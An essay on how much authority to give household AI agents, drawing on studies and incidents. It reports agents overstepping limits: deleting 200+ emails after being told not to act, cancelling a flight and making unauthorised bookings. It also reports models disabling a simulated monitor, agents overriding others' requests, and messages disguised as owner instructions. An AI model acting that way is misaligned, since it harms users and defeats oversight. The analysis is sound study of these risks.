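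| Setting | Save the purchase plan | Place the £160 order | Request the right cable | Claim the £15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Planner | Act | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Operator | Act | Act | Ask | Ask |

All three settings let the agent read records and keep private notes. Even the Operator's permission covers only this £160 purchase. An ordinary program records what Jordan has approved, checks the agent's actions against that record and refuses permission for any action it doesn't recognise, so the simulation doesn't depend on the agent to remember the setting.

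Oh and colleagues tested nine models in several harnesses, with reasoning switched off in the main runs. Claude Opus 5 took the degree of initiative the user wanted in 52.4% of tasks, and the other models did so in 39% to 51%. Many of the misses came from doing too little. When the user had told the agent to go ahead, the agents made no valid attempt 77% of the time, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 5. The 77% includes some very small models, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a parent who loosens the setting may find that the agent keeps asking.

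More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for the quality of its work from 50.0 to 58.9 out of 100, but raised its match with users' wishes only from 51% to 54%.

Thirty people, most of them students, read simulated logs of agents working over a week. The agents' results were always correct, but when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes, readers' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. When an agent started respecting them again, trust rose by only 1.27 points. A family may therefore tighten the settings for a long time after one lapse, even a harmless one.

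### How many approvals the errands need

A family could apply similar settings to the three errands. Under a strict setting, the agent asks before it changes a shared record, sends a message or spends money. Under a loose one, it acts within limits that the parents set in advance. It asks only if an act would be hard to reverse, needs an adult's consent or depends on a fact that only the family knows. These are rough counts for typical cases:

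| Errand | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| One week of meals | 6: the menu, two shops' orders, two substitutions, one changed dinner | 0 |
| One summer of camps | 12: the family calendar, a message to Priya's parents, the wish list, the payment, two waivers, two medical forms, accepting the circus place, leaving the old camp, the new camp's form, a message to the grandfather | 6: two waivers, two medical forms, the swap to circus camp, the new camp's form |
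| One coat | 11: the listing, five replies, three offers, the postage label, a refund | 3: the listing, one reply, the refund |

The count for the coat under the loose setting assumes a fixed price, so there are no offers to discuss. For meals, the loose setting has a hidden drawback, because nobody sees a draft of the menu before the food arrives. It would be worth adding one look at the draft on Sunday evening.

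In a year with 52 weeks of meals, one summer of camps and ten garments to sell, the strict setting produces 434 requests and the loose one 36. At three minutes per request, a parent would spend almost 22 hours on them under the strict setting and less than two under the loose one.

Even 22 hours may be a small part of the time the agent saves. The grocery requests take 18 minutes a week, whereas Brit Kwait estimated that a meal app saved her up to five hours. The larger problem is probably keeping the parent's attention. If 2% of the 434 requests are wrong, the parent has to spot about nine bad ones among 425 good ones. After a few months of tapping "yes", many parents would stop reading the requests, so the strict setting would still interrupt them but give them little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such approval becomes a rubber stamp. They have not measured this, but it seems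 likely to apply to a tired parent approving requests on a phone.

An agent could interrupt less by saving its requests for one evening review. In the study by Oh and colleagues, 64% of participants preferred an agent to leave extra work for later, even when reviewing it immediately would take ten minutes and put no deadline at risk. An evening review would suit the menu and the coat listing, but not a substitution while someone at the shop is packing the order, or a waiver on registration morning.

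### Limits that failed

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her main inbox after it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. She asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. In the chat that Willison (2026) reproduced, the agent labelled one of its commands a "nuclear option" while Yue was asking what it was doing.

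The limit in this case was one sentence in a long conversation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the job filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The software then compressed the earlier text and lost Yue's instruction.

According to 3DTested, the agent afterwards acknowledged that she had a right to be upset and offered to save her request for the future. A saved note should last longer than a chat message, but the model could still disregard it. Giving the agent permission to read and label emails but not delete them would be safer.

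Users can connect Instinct, an assistant they text through iMessage or WhatsApp, to their credit card, work accounts and password manager. It failed publicly several times in September 2026. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) describes a user who asked only for a flight's cancellation terms but had the flight cancelled by the assistant. A man in Los Angeles had to pay a $200 fee for a restaurant booking he hadn't authorised. Another user temporarily lost access to the booking service Resy because the assistant had sent it too many requests. These reports come mostly from the users themselves. Direct Message News thinks Instinct's engineers can probably fix such faults, but doesn't report any specific change.

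Logins make poor limits, as the flight example shows. A customer's password usually allows someone both to look up a booking and to cancel it. Unless the airline offers these permissions separately, the harness has to block the cancel button itself.

Sellers can also limit what agents are allowed to do. In November 2026, United Airlines restricted outside AI agents from booking or changing its flights, though they can still search for them (Dundas, *United to AI Booking Bots*). Such a limit doesn't depend on the agent's memory, but it works only if United can recognise agents, and it excludes careful agents along with careless ones.

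### Messages from strangers

A parent can usually distinguish a partner's note from a leaflet that came through the door. A language model receives everything as text, including the parent's request, the school's emails, web pages and messages from people who want to buy the coat. The harness can label each part, and developers train models to follow only the owner's instructions. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will do so, and a stranger's message may be written to look like an instruction from the parent or the marketplace.

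The labels can also be poor. In the simulations in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), where agents acted for different people, messages from other people's agents arrived in the same form as messages from the agent's own user.

Limits on authority are useful because they work even when the model has been fooled. An agent that answers questions about a coat for sale needs the coat's measurements and price, but not access to the family's mailbox or bank card. If a message misleads that agent, the family could lose the coat but is unlikely to lose much else.

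### Agents that don't respect their limits

A critic can object that permissions work only if the agent respects them. Agents sometimes don't, even without a hostile message. Examples include Yue's case and some of the failed safety criteria in the tests by Koc and colleagues.

Having ordinary software enforce the limits on an agent's authority is part of the answer. Paliskara and colleagues simulated groups of 4, 8 or 16 people whose agents shared a food order or a booking. One person in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Agents often checked out before reading the message about that request. Written rules against checking out early and overriding others helped, but agents still overrode one another.

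The researchers then repeated runs that had failed. With no changes, Claude Opus 5 kept to the request in 45.5% of the reruns. When software blocked the checkout until the agent had read all its messages, the rate rose to 73.1%. The same block raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 30.3% to 62.3%.

Enforcement is less reassuring when an agent is capable enough to find a way around it. If the harness blocks one card, an agent with a browser and a password manager might find another card saved in a shop account. Some models have disabled a simulated monitoring system in laboratory tests. Paliskara and colleagues also mention a real incident in which a swarm of agents took over a public wiki.

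Ability still matters when authority is limited. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control is much easier if AI doesn't become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They expect it to far outperform people in relatively few real-world tasks, and not in forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests. AI's recent progress in mathematics makes this expectation riskier to rely on, though it doesn't disprove it. For a family, the same spending cap therefore gives less assurance with a very capable model than with a weak one. A seller who relies on permissions no longer needs to argue that the model lacks every ability it could misuse, but still has to show that it can't get around the permissions.

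### Whether household mistakes are small and reversible

Supporters of limits can reply that a household agent needs less security than a power station. Most of its mistakes are small, and many can be undone. Smith could have returned the unwanted eggs or eaten them, and $200 for a restaurant booking is annoying but not a disaster. A family can put up with an agent that sometimes gets things wrong if it has a cap, a separate account and a delay before anything final.

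This is persuasive for most of the grocery errand, but getting money back may be harder than it sounds. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky" when an agent makes a bad purchase. Direct Message News notes that the rules for disputing card payments were written for fraud between people. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what each party to a sale was shown, which could help settle a dispute, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) says the protocol doesn't help when the agent buys something its owner didn't approve. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that some of the world's largest banks have told customers to be careful with AI purchases.

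Some household mistakes can't be undone, such as giving up a place in a full camp or telling Priya's parents about Maya's lonely year at school. Others can be dangerous, as when a grocery substitution contains almonds and someone is allergic, or a plan leaves a child waiting at the school gate. A spending cap would catch none of these. It makes more sense to require approval for actions that risk such mistakes than for a $60 grocery order, even though most of them cost nothing.

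### What limits on one agent cannot cover

Suppose Maya's and Priya's families each have an agent that stays within its budget and gets every approval it needs. At 7 a.m. Priya's agent books circus camp. Maya's agent finds it full and books ball hockey, the second choice her parents agreed to. Although neither agent has broken a rule, the girls will spend the week apart.

Paliskara and colleagues found that this kind of result is common when each person has a separate agent. In the shared orders and bookings, a single agent acting for everyone honoured the special request about twice as often as separate agents that could message one another. The single agent also did better in the nine safety scenarios, such as one where a user had to eat early because of medication.

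In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed it, so lack of communication wasn't the main problem. But that agent had the message in its text when it completed the order or booking in only 47% to 67% of runs. It honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it had the message, compared with 19% to 36% when it didn't.

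One of the remedies tested was a limit on authority in the usual sense, which let only a lead agent check out. With that limit, Claude Opus 5 kept to the request in 47.4% of the reruns, about the same as with no change. The remedy that worked instead checked what the agent had read. The shop or booking site would have to build that check, because neither family can impose it on the other's agent.

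Agents can also interfere with one another by being too alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to share capacity for eight jobs. When every agent in a group received a different number in its instructions, groups running on the model Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average, up from 6.00 with no number. When all nine received the same number, the average was 5.12. Different numbers also helped Gemini, but not Haiku. If thousands of Toronto families used the same agent on registration morning, their agents might all try to book the same camps while places elsewhere stayed empty.

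Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a much larger version of this problem, in which an agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause "catastrophically widespread data loss" by misbehaving. They consider the concentration of power in one company a bigger problem than the accident itself, and they favour resilience and decentralisation in response. A family that limits its own agent's spending still has no control over how many other families use the same agent.
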